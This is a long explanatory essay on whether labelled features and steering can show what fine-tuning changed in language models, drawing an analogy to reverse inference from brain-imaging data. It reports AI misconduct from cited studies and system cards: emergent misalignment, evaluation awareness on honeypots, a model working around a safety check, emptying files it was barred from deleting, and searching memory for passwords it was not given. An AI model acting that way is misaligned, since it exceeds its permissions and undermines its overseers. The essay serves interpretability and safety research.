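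The words are an imperfect guide to what the studies were about. In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues found 647 studies reporting activity within 8 mm of one of the seven points previously linked to pain. They classified the first 240 by topic, using titles and abstracts. Pain was the topic of 12%, about the same share as language, emotion, attention or memory each had. Half concerned some form of cognition. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that this analysis was flawed and understated the region's role in pain, and that posterior probabilities across the whole dACC still favoured pain over executive, conflict and salience processes.

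The 12% weakens their claim less than it seems to. If pain is the topic of about 3.5% of all studies, it is more than three times as likely to be the topic of a study that finds activity at that point. Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers, since activity in the dACC is evidence for pain even though most studies that find it are about something else. But the title of the 2015 paper encourages readers to infer pain from the activity, which the data don't support.

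Reading studies by hand avoids the problem of ambiguous words, but one conventional review can take hundreds of hours, according to *Neurosynth Compose*, a 2026 paper on a newer platform for such analyses. Reading by hand also can't correct for experiments that nobody has run.

### In defence of reverse inference

Several writers have argued that the criticism went too far. One defence is that researchers know which task people were doing, so every probability in Bayes' rule should be specific to that task. Calzavarini and Cevolani attribute this defence to Hutzler (2014) and others. Poldrack had already said that the prior should be task-specific, and *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* repeats his point for studies of shoppers. Making the other probabilities task-specific too can change the result substantially.

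Suppose researchers want to know whether people silently name the objects in pictures they are looking at. Across all tasks, Broca's area was active in 8.5% of comparisons that didn't involve language. If most of the other things that activate it don't occur when people look at pictures, the rate without naming might be only 2% for this task. If the rate with naming is still 19%, the Bayes factor rises from 2.3 to about 9.5, and a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of about 0.9. A region with many functions can therefore be informative in a task that involves few of them. Estimating the 2% is difficult because it requires data from the same task with people known not to be naming the objects.

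The philosopher Edouard Machery (2014) proposed dropping the prior. As Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise his view, researchers should compare only how probable the activity is under each hypothesis. If the dACC is active in, say, 30% of pain tasks and 10% of touch tasks, its activity favours pain over touch by three to one, whatever share of the database each takes up. This removes the advantage "motor" had as a popular subject. But the comparison doesn't show that pain is probable, and it doesn't assess a third process that nobody compared. It also works best for pairs of specific hypotheses, because the probability of activity given "not pain" is an average over everything else in the database and so still depends on what researchers have studied.

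Evidence from outside the scanner can strengthen a reverse inference by raising the prior probability that the mental process occurred. Poldrack's example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that some moral dilemmas engage emotion. People took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save others than to disapprove of it, while the reverse was true for less personal dilemmas. The researchers took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) repeats critics' objection that the brain regions in question serve several functions, which makes the scans a very weak test of the theory.

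Calzavarini and Cevolani think Yarkoni was too pessimistic, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the strength of a reverse inference. If activity in the dACC raises the probability of pain from 3.5% to 14% and that of movement from 18% to 20%, movement has the higher posterior but pain has the higher Bayes factor. The posterior is the right measure for guessing what someone in the scanner is doing, and the Bayes factor is the right one for judging how much evidence the activity adds. This difference explains some of the disagreement, but it doesn't justify inferring pain from dACC activity, since a posterior of 14% is low.

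Calzavarini and Cevolani's more useful proposal is to separate two uses of reverse inference. In strong reverse inference, researchers accept a process as the best explanation of the activity. But the best explanation they considered may still be a bad one, as when pain was compared with only a few alternatives. In weak reverse inference, they treat the process as a hypothesis worth testing, which Poldrack had also recommended. Calzavarini and Cevolani cite a 2016 study by Pauli and colleagues that used Neurosynth to examine the striatum, a region best known for its role in reward and movement. One part of it was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which most researchers had attributed to the cortex. An association between words and coordinates can't establish that this part of the striatum helps people do arithmetic, but it gives researchers a reason to run an experiment. The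 experiment must use new data, because testing the idea on the studies that suggested it would be circular.

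## Reverse inference from feature labels

Researchers comparing two language models use a feature's label to interpret its activity, much as neuroscientists use earlier studies to interpret activity in a brain region. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on sales conversations, finds that a feature labelled "deception" has become more active, and concludes that training made the model deceptive. As with a brain region, that conclusion depends on how often the feature is active without any deception, and the label doesn't include that rate.

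### How often a "deception" feature means deception

Suppose the feature fires on 90% of deceptive passages and on 5% of other passages, and that 1% of all passages are deceptive. In 100,000 passages, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and on 4,950 of the 99,000 others. Only 900 of the 5,850 passages it fires on, or about 15%, are deceptive.

The feature is still a good detector. A firing multiplies the odds of deception by 18, whereas activity in Broca's area multiplied the odds of language by only 2.3. The result is as low as 15% because deception is rare in this text, and it changes when the text does:

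| Text (invented figures) | Deceptive passages | Feature fires on honest passages | Share of firings that are on deceptive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| General web text | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Sales calls | 20% | 5% | 82% |
| Fraud investigators' reports | 20% | 40% | 36% |

The feature would fire on 22% of passages from the sales calls, compared with about 6% on the web. A team that compared the two would see the feature's activity almost quadruple even though the model hadn't changed. The fraud reports contain as much deception as the sales calls, but their honest passages often discuss lies, so most firings there are false alarms.

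Running both models on the same text holds the share of deceptive passages constant, but then the label explains very little of the rise in firing rate. Suppose the rate on web text goes from 5.85% to 8% after fine-tuning. Even if the feature now fires on every deceptive passage, that adds only 0.1 percentage points, so the other 2.05 points must come from honest passages. The fine-tuned model may have begun to plan deceptions while it reads honest text, or the feature may now also respond to persuasive wording.

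The team also draws a conclusion about what the model does from a label that only describes passages of text. The feature could activate while the model reads a fraudster's email, writes dialogue for a villain or explains why it won't lie.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Features are usually labeled from the passages that activate them most, which show what a feature responds to at its peak but not how selective it is. Suppose the "deception" feature fires at strength 10 on a tenth of deceptive passages and on one in 10,000 honest ones, and at strength 1 whenever else it fires. In a million passages, 10,000 of them deceptive, it fires strongly about 1,100 times, and 91% of those firings are on deceptive passages. Someone who reads 20 of the passages with strong firings will see about 18 deceptive ones and label the feature "deception".

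The weak firings number about 57,000, and 86% of them are on honest passages. The weak firings also make up 84% of the feature's total activity. Model diffing usually ranks features by their average activation, so a feature can rise in the ranking because of weak firings that nobody read when writing the label. Reading a random sample of firings at every strength would reveal the problem.

The choice of dataset can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date and reported an event. The top sentences from a collection of novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each dataset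 on its own would have suggested a clear but different label for the same neuron.

Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most, and in 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across four datasets, the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns. However, both people found a pattern in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in the model's activation space. An obvious theme in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents anything in the model.

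Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by how sentences are arranged in the space. Each dataset occupied its own region, and similar sentences lay close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tended to be neighbours and resemble one another. Some directions did have a more consistent meaning. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction for 27% of the word-neuron pairs tested, but only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

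The study covered 25 neurons and 33 random directions in one old model. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because neurons are hard to interpret. The study's advice to check an interpretation on several datasets still applies to autoencoder features, since their labels come from the same kind of evidence.

### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

Because some models write out their reasoning before they answer, researchers have searched for features that represent reasoning. They typically collect reasoning text and ordinary text and pick the features whose activity differs most between the two. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are more common in reasoning text, so a feature that detects only those words would rank highly.

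Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens in six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. They compared ordinary web text with two collections of reasoning text (solutions to hard mathematics problems and answers to general questions). For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features with the largest standardised difference in peak activity between the reasoning text and the web text. In their main models, these features differed by an average of 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large.

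They then looked up the words that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Some versions added three single tokens, and others added short phrases or a token with the words that usually precede it. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates became more active.

That range includes small effects, from 0.2 standard deviations upwards, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by whichever insertion method worked best. In the 14 combinations that used their main models, between 23% and 66% of features showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Even the lower figure is a problem for a method that is supposed to find reasoning, because inserting three words into a web page doesn't turn its text into reasoning.

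For each candidate that did not respond, the language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected and built counterexamples over up to ten rounds. In one kind of counterexample, text without reasoning had to activate the feature to at least half of its highest level on the original reasoning samples. In the other, a paraphrase of a reasoning passage had to keep the meaning but bring the activation below 5% of that level. After reviewing all the evidence, Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and was highly confident that 236 of them tracked something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of textbook problems.

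### Why sparsity favours the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. In their simplified model, the activation for a reasoning passage is

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that appears in most reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random and spreads evenly over $m$ other directions, with an expected squared length of 1.

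The autoencoder in this model has a feature for every direction, so it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly. But its loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of feature activity. It minimizes the total loss by reducing every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and setting any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $m = 100$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and so stays above zero. The rest of the reasoning has the same total size as the cue, but each of its 100 coordinates is typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2. Fewer than 5% exceed the cut-off, and about 1% of the squared length of the reasoning component remains. This remainder shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per token.

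The same argument could apply to deception, which takes many forms but often comes with words like "secret" and "lie". However, the argument assumes that the behaviour has no stable direction of its own. If a language model used one direction whenever it went back to correct a mistake, for example, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments and don't claim that it describes how autoencoders learn.

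### Are the criteria too strict?

To count as genuine, a feature had to be active on reasoning, inactive on other text that used the same phrases, and still active when the reasoning was reworded. The "deception" feature, which fires on 90% of deceptive passages and 5% of honest ones, would probably fail. Each firing multiplies the odds of deception by 18, but the feature also fires on thousands of honest passages, so someone looking for three strong false alarms would soon find them. A counterexample shows that errors exist, but reverse inference depends on how common they are in the text being studied.

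The tests also concern the text the model reads, which may not reflect the model's own reasoning. A model can draw inferences while it predicts the next word of an ordinary news story, and it may not need to reason when it reads a finished solution. A feature that tracked the model's own reasoning could therefore activate on the story and stay inactive on the solution, and both results would count against it. The passages in the contrast were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for reasoning that develops over a page. Choosing candidates by their single highest activation may also favour features that spike on one word.

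The result of zero out of 248 could also be due to the judge, not only the features. Running the same procedure on features that few people would dispute, such as one for French text, would show whether any feature can pass.

These objections apply mainly to the counterexamples. The insertion results are rates, so they don't depend on how strictly anyone defines reasoning. The definition is also reasonable for the claim it was meant to test, that one feature represents reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues accept that a feature might respond to both the cue and the reasoning, and that reasoning might be spread over many features. They also grant that features that fail their tests can still be useful for monitoring or steering.

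For model diffing, the result means "reasoning" features are likely to become more active after fine-tuning on written-out solutions whether or not the model reasons better, because the training also teaches it the vocabulary. To attribute the increase to better reasoning, a team would need to find the same increase on reasoning that avoids the usual phrases.

### The "toxic persona" feature

The evidence for the best-known feature in research on emergent misalignment goes well beyond its label. Wang and colleagues chose the feature because its activation rose in misaligned models and because of its effect in steering. They interpreted it only afterwards, so the label did not influence their choice.

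The researchers based the label on public web pages and real chatbot conversations, using their own reading and descriptions written by OpenAI's o3 model. The web examples fit the label only loosely. They include a conversation in which German airmen joke about firing on houses during the Second World War, an ironic account of the history of Texas, and a news report on an award for sexist remarks. All three contain offensive material, but only the first consists mainly of quotations from morally questionable characters. The chat examples fit better, and include instructions for the chatbot to play a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law.

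Wang and colleagues then tested the interpretation on other data. They collected 15,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and 15,000 harmless requests. A language model marked the jailbreaks that asked for a "transgressive" persona described in detail. When one of these persona jailbreaks was randomly paired with a harmless request, the feature was more active on the jailbreak in 96% of pairs. When it was paired with another kind of jailbreak, the feature was more active on the persona jailbreak in 93% of pairs.

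Even a 96% score can leave many false alarms. If activity followed bell curves of equal width on both kinds of prompt, a threshold that caught 90% of persona jailbreaks would also catch about 12% of harmless requests. If 1% of all prompts were persona jailbreaks, only about 7% of flagged prompts would be persona jailbreaks. The real distributions probably aren't exact bell curves, but the score was measured on balanced samples and can't be read as the probability that a flagged prompt is a persona jailbreak.

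Several of the study's findings would hold even if the feature had only a number and no descriptive label. The feature became more active in the misaligned models, and the original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when the researchers steered with it. Subtracting the feature's direction made the misaligned models behave better. Adding it made the original model better at predicting the incorrect training answers and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones, which helps explain why training on incorrect answers would amplify the feature.

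The label matters for the further claim that the feature represents a character from pretraining that fine-tuning amplified. The feature might instead represent only contempt for other people or a willingness to break rules. The jailbreak test only partly separates these possibilities, because the marked prompts had to both be transgressive and describe a persona. Testing the feature on prompts that ask for a harmless character, such as a cheerful pirate, and on offensive text with no character would separate them better.

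Some evidence for personas comes from outside the autoencoder. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or other characters. This supports the general idea, but it comes from a different model than the one in which the feature was found.

The other nine features show that a label can be a poor guide to a feature's effect. Steering GPT-4o with "first person narrative" or "miscellaneous fiction" also made it misaligned, though neither label suggests misalignment. The toxic persona feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, although some of those models scored as misaligned. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the answers scored as misaligned were just garbled, but low activation still doesn't guarantee a good alignment score.

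Vetter and colleagues used labels to choose which features to steer with, looking for descriptions that mentioned topics such as jailbreaks, uncensored personas, manipulation or mockery. A fifth of these candidates produced misalignment, so a suspicious label was useful but usually wrong about the feature's effect.

### Harmless training can move the same directions

To judge whether a shift in a labelled direction indicates that a model has become misaligned, we need to know how often that direction shifts in models that became misaligned and in models that did not. Error rates for detecting deceptive passages don't measure this.

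Nghiem, Ho and colleagues make such a comparison in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). They built directions for seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking, by contrasting a model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to be safe and to ignore all safety limits. They then measured how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters moved along these directions during fine-tuning.

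Most of the movement was along one line, towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the model in the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but less far. Going by the labels, one would conclude that the mathematics training made these models more power-seeking, but it did not make them misaligned. The distance moved did not reliably predict misalignment either. Two Llama models moved equally far along the line, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

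Nghiem and colleagues got better results by ignoring what the labels seemed to imply. They trained a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from all seven readings, using fine-tuning runs whose outcome they had measured. On three new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Almost half of those checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1% were dangerous, about a third of the flags would be correct. The relationship between the readings and the misalignment rate can also change with the training method, so a team would need to recalibrate the model for a new setup.

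### Features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card

Developers now use labelled features in their safety reports for new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the company believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The audit used a single autoencoder to compare an early version of the model, saved after pretraining, with the final one. The texts used for the comparison included "honeypots" (invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave), with ordinary documents and chat questions as controls.

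Several features related to fakery were among the ten that rose most on the honeypots. The researchers highlighted four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They concluded that the model's internal representations of being evaluated had strengthened during training.

The comparison avoids several of the errors described earlier. In the main set of honeypots, both versions received the same prompts, so differences in the text or in the model's own answers can't explain the rise. Ordinary documents showed little change. Many features changed on chat questions, but they mostly tracked formatting. The rise in the four features was therefore a real change in the model, though it did not appear on all text.

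But none of the four labels mentions evaluation. The honeypots are fictional, a language model wrote many of them, and some closely resemble scenarios discussed on AI safety websites. All four features could correctly describe the text without representing a test. The model had also been trained on scenarios very similar to the main honeypots, so it may have become better at recognizing their style.

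The choice of features leaves room for interpretation too. An automated system wrote most of the labels, but people rewrote the labels of features that interested them. One feature with a rewritten label, "sexual/NSFW roleplay", rose more than any other on scenarios about financial crime, but it is not among the four. A reader could emphasise "roleplay" and count the feature as a sign of evaluation awareness, or emphasise "sexual" and leave it out. The top ten also included features for colons in data files, business email and Japanese characters.

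The strongest support comes from other evidence. More than 80% of the model's answers to the main honeypots included a statement that the situation seemed to be a test, a higher share than for earlier versions. This raises the prior probability, much as slow answers did for the study of emotion and moral dilemmas. The researchers also steered against the four features, against six others, and against directions that don't depend on anyone's reading of a feature. They built these directions from pairs of sentences, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

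Suppressing any of these directions reduced the model's talk of tests. Some raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to as much as 8% or 9%, while ten random features did not raise it. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero throughout. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it weakens both. It considers this less likely because the features don't appear to concern ethics, but that judgment again relies on the feature labels, whose accuracy is in question.

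The card also treats it as somewhat reassuring that no feature for deception or secrecy stood out in the ranking, though it calls the experiments far from airtight. If the invented "deception" feature did not activate on a passage, the probability that the passage is deceptive would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. But a list of the largest increases can omit a small one, and a feature that activates on 90% of the deceptions in web text might not activate on the kind a language model would attempt.

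*Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in Transformer, claims knowledge in its headline, but its text says only that the features suggest the model represented something artificial or test-like about the scenarios.

### Later system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using features to search training records for worrying behaviour. The system flagged a record if a chosen feature's peak activity was in the top 1% for a reference set. Each feature would flag about 1% of ordinary records at this threshold, and 50 independent features would together flag about 40%. The researchers therefore had Claude group the results and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.

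The researchers interpreted some labels more cautiously than others. In one record, the model couldn't delete some files, so it emptied them, while a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. The card describes the model as internally representing its violation of the restriction as morally wrong. In another record, features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model worked around a safety check. The researchers concluded only that these features tracked the workaround, not that the model thought it was wrong. This weaker conclusion depends less on the labels being accurate.

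The same card gives something close to an error rate for evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for signs of it using a language model that was trained to describe activations in words and can invent details. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, compared with only 7 of about 2,700 turns in real coding sessions inside the company. Signs were about 29 times as common in the audits as in the coding sessions. However, the audits involved far more dramatic situations, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more frequent in high-stakes real use.

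By June 2026, Anthropic had reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. But activations that differ between the two settings could reflect any consistent difference between them, such as subject matter.

The Mythos card also shows the risk of reading a rise in a labelled feature as a change in character. In one record, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had not been given, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying that feature made the model search less, because it more often stopped and refused. A rise in the feature after training might therefore accompany more risky behaviour or more caution. The researchers also found that a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and they saw no clear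 relation between how much a feature's activity shifted and the effect of steering with it.

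## What steering and ablation can establish

Anthropic's researchers found that the "unsafe and risky code" feature could make Claude Mythos Preview more cautious only because they amplified it and watched what happened. Interventions of this kind are the usual answer to both circular analysis and reverse inference. They add a new measurement, and a feature's effect on behaviour is the same whatever its label. But each intervention supports a particular claim. When the medical team steers with its "bedside manner" feature and gets warmer answers, it could have any of four claims in mind:

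1. Adding the direction can make a model's answers warmer.
2. The fine-tuned model uses the direction when it writes its own warm answers.
3. Fine-tuning created the direction or changed how the model uses it.
4. The label "bedside manner" describes what the direction does in the model.

The steering result supports only the claim that the direction can produce warmth. The team has to remove the direction while the fine-tuned model answers normally to find out whether the model uses it, and compare interventions in both models to find out whether training changed it. To test the label, the team needs an experiment that would come out differently if the label were wrong. For example, adding a direction that makes the word "sorry" more likely might produce warmer answers even if neither model normally uses that direction to comfort anyone.

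### Why activations alone don't predict an effect

Suppose that "bedside manner" and a second feature, for addressing the patient as "you", activate equally in every dialogue, and that the warmth of an answer depends only on the second. In the data, warmth rises whenever "bedside manner" rises, but steering with "bedside manner" alone does not change warmth. A model in which warmth depended only on "bedside manner" would produce the same data, so no statistic computed from that data can distinguish the two models.

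Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $F(h)$ be the model's output for an activation $h$, let $h_1$ be one of the activations in the data, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to every difference between activations in the data. Then

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on all the data. But adding a steering vector $v$ changes $F_\zeta$ by $\zeta \cdot v$ more than it changes $F$. Unless $v$ lies entirely within the directions in which the data vary, that extra amount can be any number, positive or negative. In their own experiment, each group of test prompts had at most 11 members, whose activations can differ in at most 10 dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lay outside those dimensions.

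Researchers who have the model can get the missing information from its gradient $\nabla F$, which gives the rate at which the output $F$ changes as the activation $h$ moves in any direction. If an intervention changes the activation by $\Delta(h)$, its predicted effect is the average of $\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)$ over the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe in four models. They selected features on one set of prompts and ablated them on another. When an ablation changed the probability of the correct answer, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

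The probe scored worse than chance partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong and because the probe read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the features were never active. Still, the gradient detected effects that the probe did not. The ranking score used in model diffing is also computed from activations alone, so it is unsurprising that Vetter and colleagues found no relation between a feature's shift and its effect in steering.

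The gradient also has limits, because it describes the effect of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered as far as each feature's highest observed activation, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect for nearly every feature. At five times that strength, the measured effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half for most features, so a team that plans to steer that hard has to run the experiment.

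### Comparing with random directions

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B towards using analogies. Random vectors left the study's overall score at about 3.22, while the real vector raised it to 3.94. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested seven behaviours in four models, fixing the layer and strength of each intervention before the final test. The real directions did substantially better than random ones of equal length.

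Random directions sometimes have an effect, especially at high strengths. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories towards or away from social events, and its random direction lowered the measure of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, steering away from social events reduced the measure by about 24 points compared with no steering, so the random direction produced a reduction more than a quarter as large. The study used only one random direction, and another might have had no effect or a larger one.

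Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, because a model reacts strongly to some directions and barely at all to others. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$, the change in the model's next-token predictions is roughly

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v,$$

where the matrix $F$ (here the Fisher information, not the output function above) describes the model's sensitivity to each direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjusted the strength of every control until it changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount as the real direction. They were testing a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, which raised their score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions did as well, but one in twenty raised it by at least 2.35, more than half the real effect.

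A random direction is also a weak baseline. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it will almost certainly be nearly orthogonal to any direction the model uses. In this test, the cosine similarity between the random directions and the real one was typically about 0.01. Outperforming random directions shows that the choice of direction matters, but a direction for formality or for disagreeing with the user might outperform them too.

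Luo and colleagues built harder control directions from the same pairs of contrasting examples by randomly swapping which example in each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 control directions beat the real one, and the real direction failed the strict threshold they had preregistered. But all four had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the real direction, and a quarter of the 320 had at least 0.5. Shuffling the labels had left much of the real direction in place, so this control can be too hard to beat.

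When researchers alter a sparse autoencoder feature, a natural comparison is to alter other features from the same dictionary. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* did this in a small network that forecasts the volatility of share prices. Five groups of features appeared consistently in autoencoders trained with different random seeds, but only one group changed the forecasts more than randomly chosen features did when altered. For instance, the features contained information about the current share price, but altering the feature for the share price had no more effect than altering a random one.

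### Whether the model uses the direction

A steering vector can outperform every control and still work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that made Llama translate English words into Spanish and Qwen put verbs into the past tense. They compared each vector with the change that occurs at the same layer when good examples in the prompt lead the model to do the task without steering. The effective vectors were 26 times as long as this natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. When scaled down to the length of the natural change, they had almost no effect.

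Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a direction. If the fine-tuned model's answers turn colder when the team removes the "bedside manner" direction, the model was depending on it in some way. If the answers don't change, the model may still have been using the direction, because other components may have compensated for its loss.

Ablation can understate a component's contribution when other components compensate for its removal. Suppose one component adds 2.0 to the score of a warm reply and a second adds 0.5. If the team removes the first and the second then adds 2.0, the total falls only from 2.5 to 2.0, and the first component appears to have contributed 0.5. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of self-repair in language models. After researchers ablated attention heads (components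 that move information between tokens), later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied with the input. The team can check for compensation by holding the later components at their original outputs during the ablation. It can also remove several related features together, which is how Bricken and colleagues stopped their sleeper agent after removing one feature had failed.

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Temporarily silencing it disrupts the birds' singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss had disturbed other circuits that could function without the region. Setting a feature to zero is also a sudden change, and it can put the later layers in a state that did not occur in training.

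### What steering the base model shows

These tests do not show that training changed anything if they are run only on the fine-tuned model, because the base model might use the same direction in the same way. Kassem and colleagues therefore steered both the base and fine-tuned versions of their ten model organisms with the features that Delta-Crosscoder ranked highest. They used prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and ten steering strengths, five positive and five negative.

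In the models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, one feature controlled misalignment. Adding it to the base model produced misaligned answers that it didn't otherwise give. Kassem and colleagues concluded that the capability was present but normally inactive, because the steered base model contains none of the weight changes from fine-tuning. The researchers add the feature's direction at one layer, and the model's original later layers turn it into a harmful answer. Those layers must already have been able to do so, and fine-tuning only had to activate the direction. The toxic persona feature had the same effect in the original GPT-4o.

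This argument is weaker when the behaviour involves a specific fact. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the base model correctly disagreed, but it agreed when steered. The base model is unlikely to have already contained this claim in a latent form, since the researchers who built the model organism made it up. The steering direction came from a crosscoder trained on both models, so it may have carried some of the new content into the base model. The question also contained the number, so steering may have needed only to produce a "yes". Asking about other wrong temperatures would help distinguish these possibilities.

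The organism with a preference for cats gave a mixed result. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the fine-tuned model and asked for its favourite animal, it said it had none. Adding the feature to the base model made it express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The base model could apparently express fondness for animals, but adding the feature wasn't enough to make it prefer cats.

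Subtracting the misalignment feature from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment less than adding the feature to the base models increased it. Kassem and colleagues suggest that the feature amplifies harmful answers but has no equal and opposite role in suppressing them. Another explanation is that fine-tuning gave the models more than one route to misaligned answers.

If steering fails in the base model, the result is harder to interpret. The later layers may lack the ability, as Bricken and colleagues argued when steering failed in their pretrained baseline, or the direction may represent something slightly different in the base model.

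### The swap test

A more direct way to test what training changed is to exchange values between the two models. Both models process the same text. At each token, the team replaces the fine-tuned model's value along the direction $d$ (a vector of length 1) with the base model's value, and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \left[(h_{\text{base}} - h_{\text{fine-tuned}}) \cdot d\right] d.$$

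If the value along $d$ is 0.36 in the fine-tuned model and 0.30 in the base model, swapping in the base model's value sets it to 0.30, whereas ablation sets it to zero. If training had left the direction alone and both models depended on it equally, ablation would still make the answers colder, but the swap would change nothing. The swap also changes the value only by as much as training did.

The team then does the reverse, by putting the fine-tuned model's value into the base model. The two results together can distinguish cases that either one would confuse:

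| What produces the extra warmth | Base value in fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned value in base model |
|---|---|---|
| The change along this direction alone | Warmth goes | Warmth appears |
| Changes along this direction and another, both needed | Warmth goes | No effect |
| Changes along this direction and another, either enough | No effect | Warmth appears |
| Changes elsewhere only | No effect | No effect |

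Real results will usually be partial. When two directions work together, the team also has to swap both at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) compared changing two components together with changing them one at a time, within single models, in 185 runs where the researchers expected the components to interact. In 171 of those runs, changing both together made the interaction more than ten times as visible.

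In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran a swap test on whole layers. Their model, a 28-layer Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers to general questions 35% of the time. Replacing its activations with the base model's lowered the rate to 4% at layer 10 and to between 0% and 3% from layer 12 onwards. Adding random noise as large as the difference between the two models' activations left the rate between 23% and 39%, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

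The reverse swap was much less effective. The base model became misaligned only when most of its layers were replaced with fine-tuned ones. Sharma and Trivedi therefore warn against concluding that the change is located in the first 10 or 12 layers. Changes in the later layers may also contribute to misalignment, even though they cannot restore it when those layers receive the base model's activations.

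In a larger Qwen model, the swap partly separated two effects of the training. At layer 20, it cut misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%, while medical advice quality recovered only to 58 out of 100, compared with 82 for the base model. But a whole layer contains every feature, so none of these results shows which direction was responsible.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) used narrower swaps. It identified a plane in the activations with a regular Fourier (wave-like) structure, which was the easiest structure to describe. Moving the fine-tuned model's values in that plane into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Moving the values along a small set of directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions were enough to recover more than 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

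Even a successful swap doesn't locate the weights that training changed, because the value along a direction at layer 18 depends on all the earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats swapped activations as a way to trace where a signal flows after something else has produced it.

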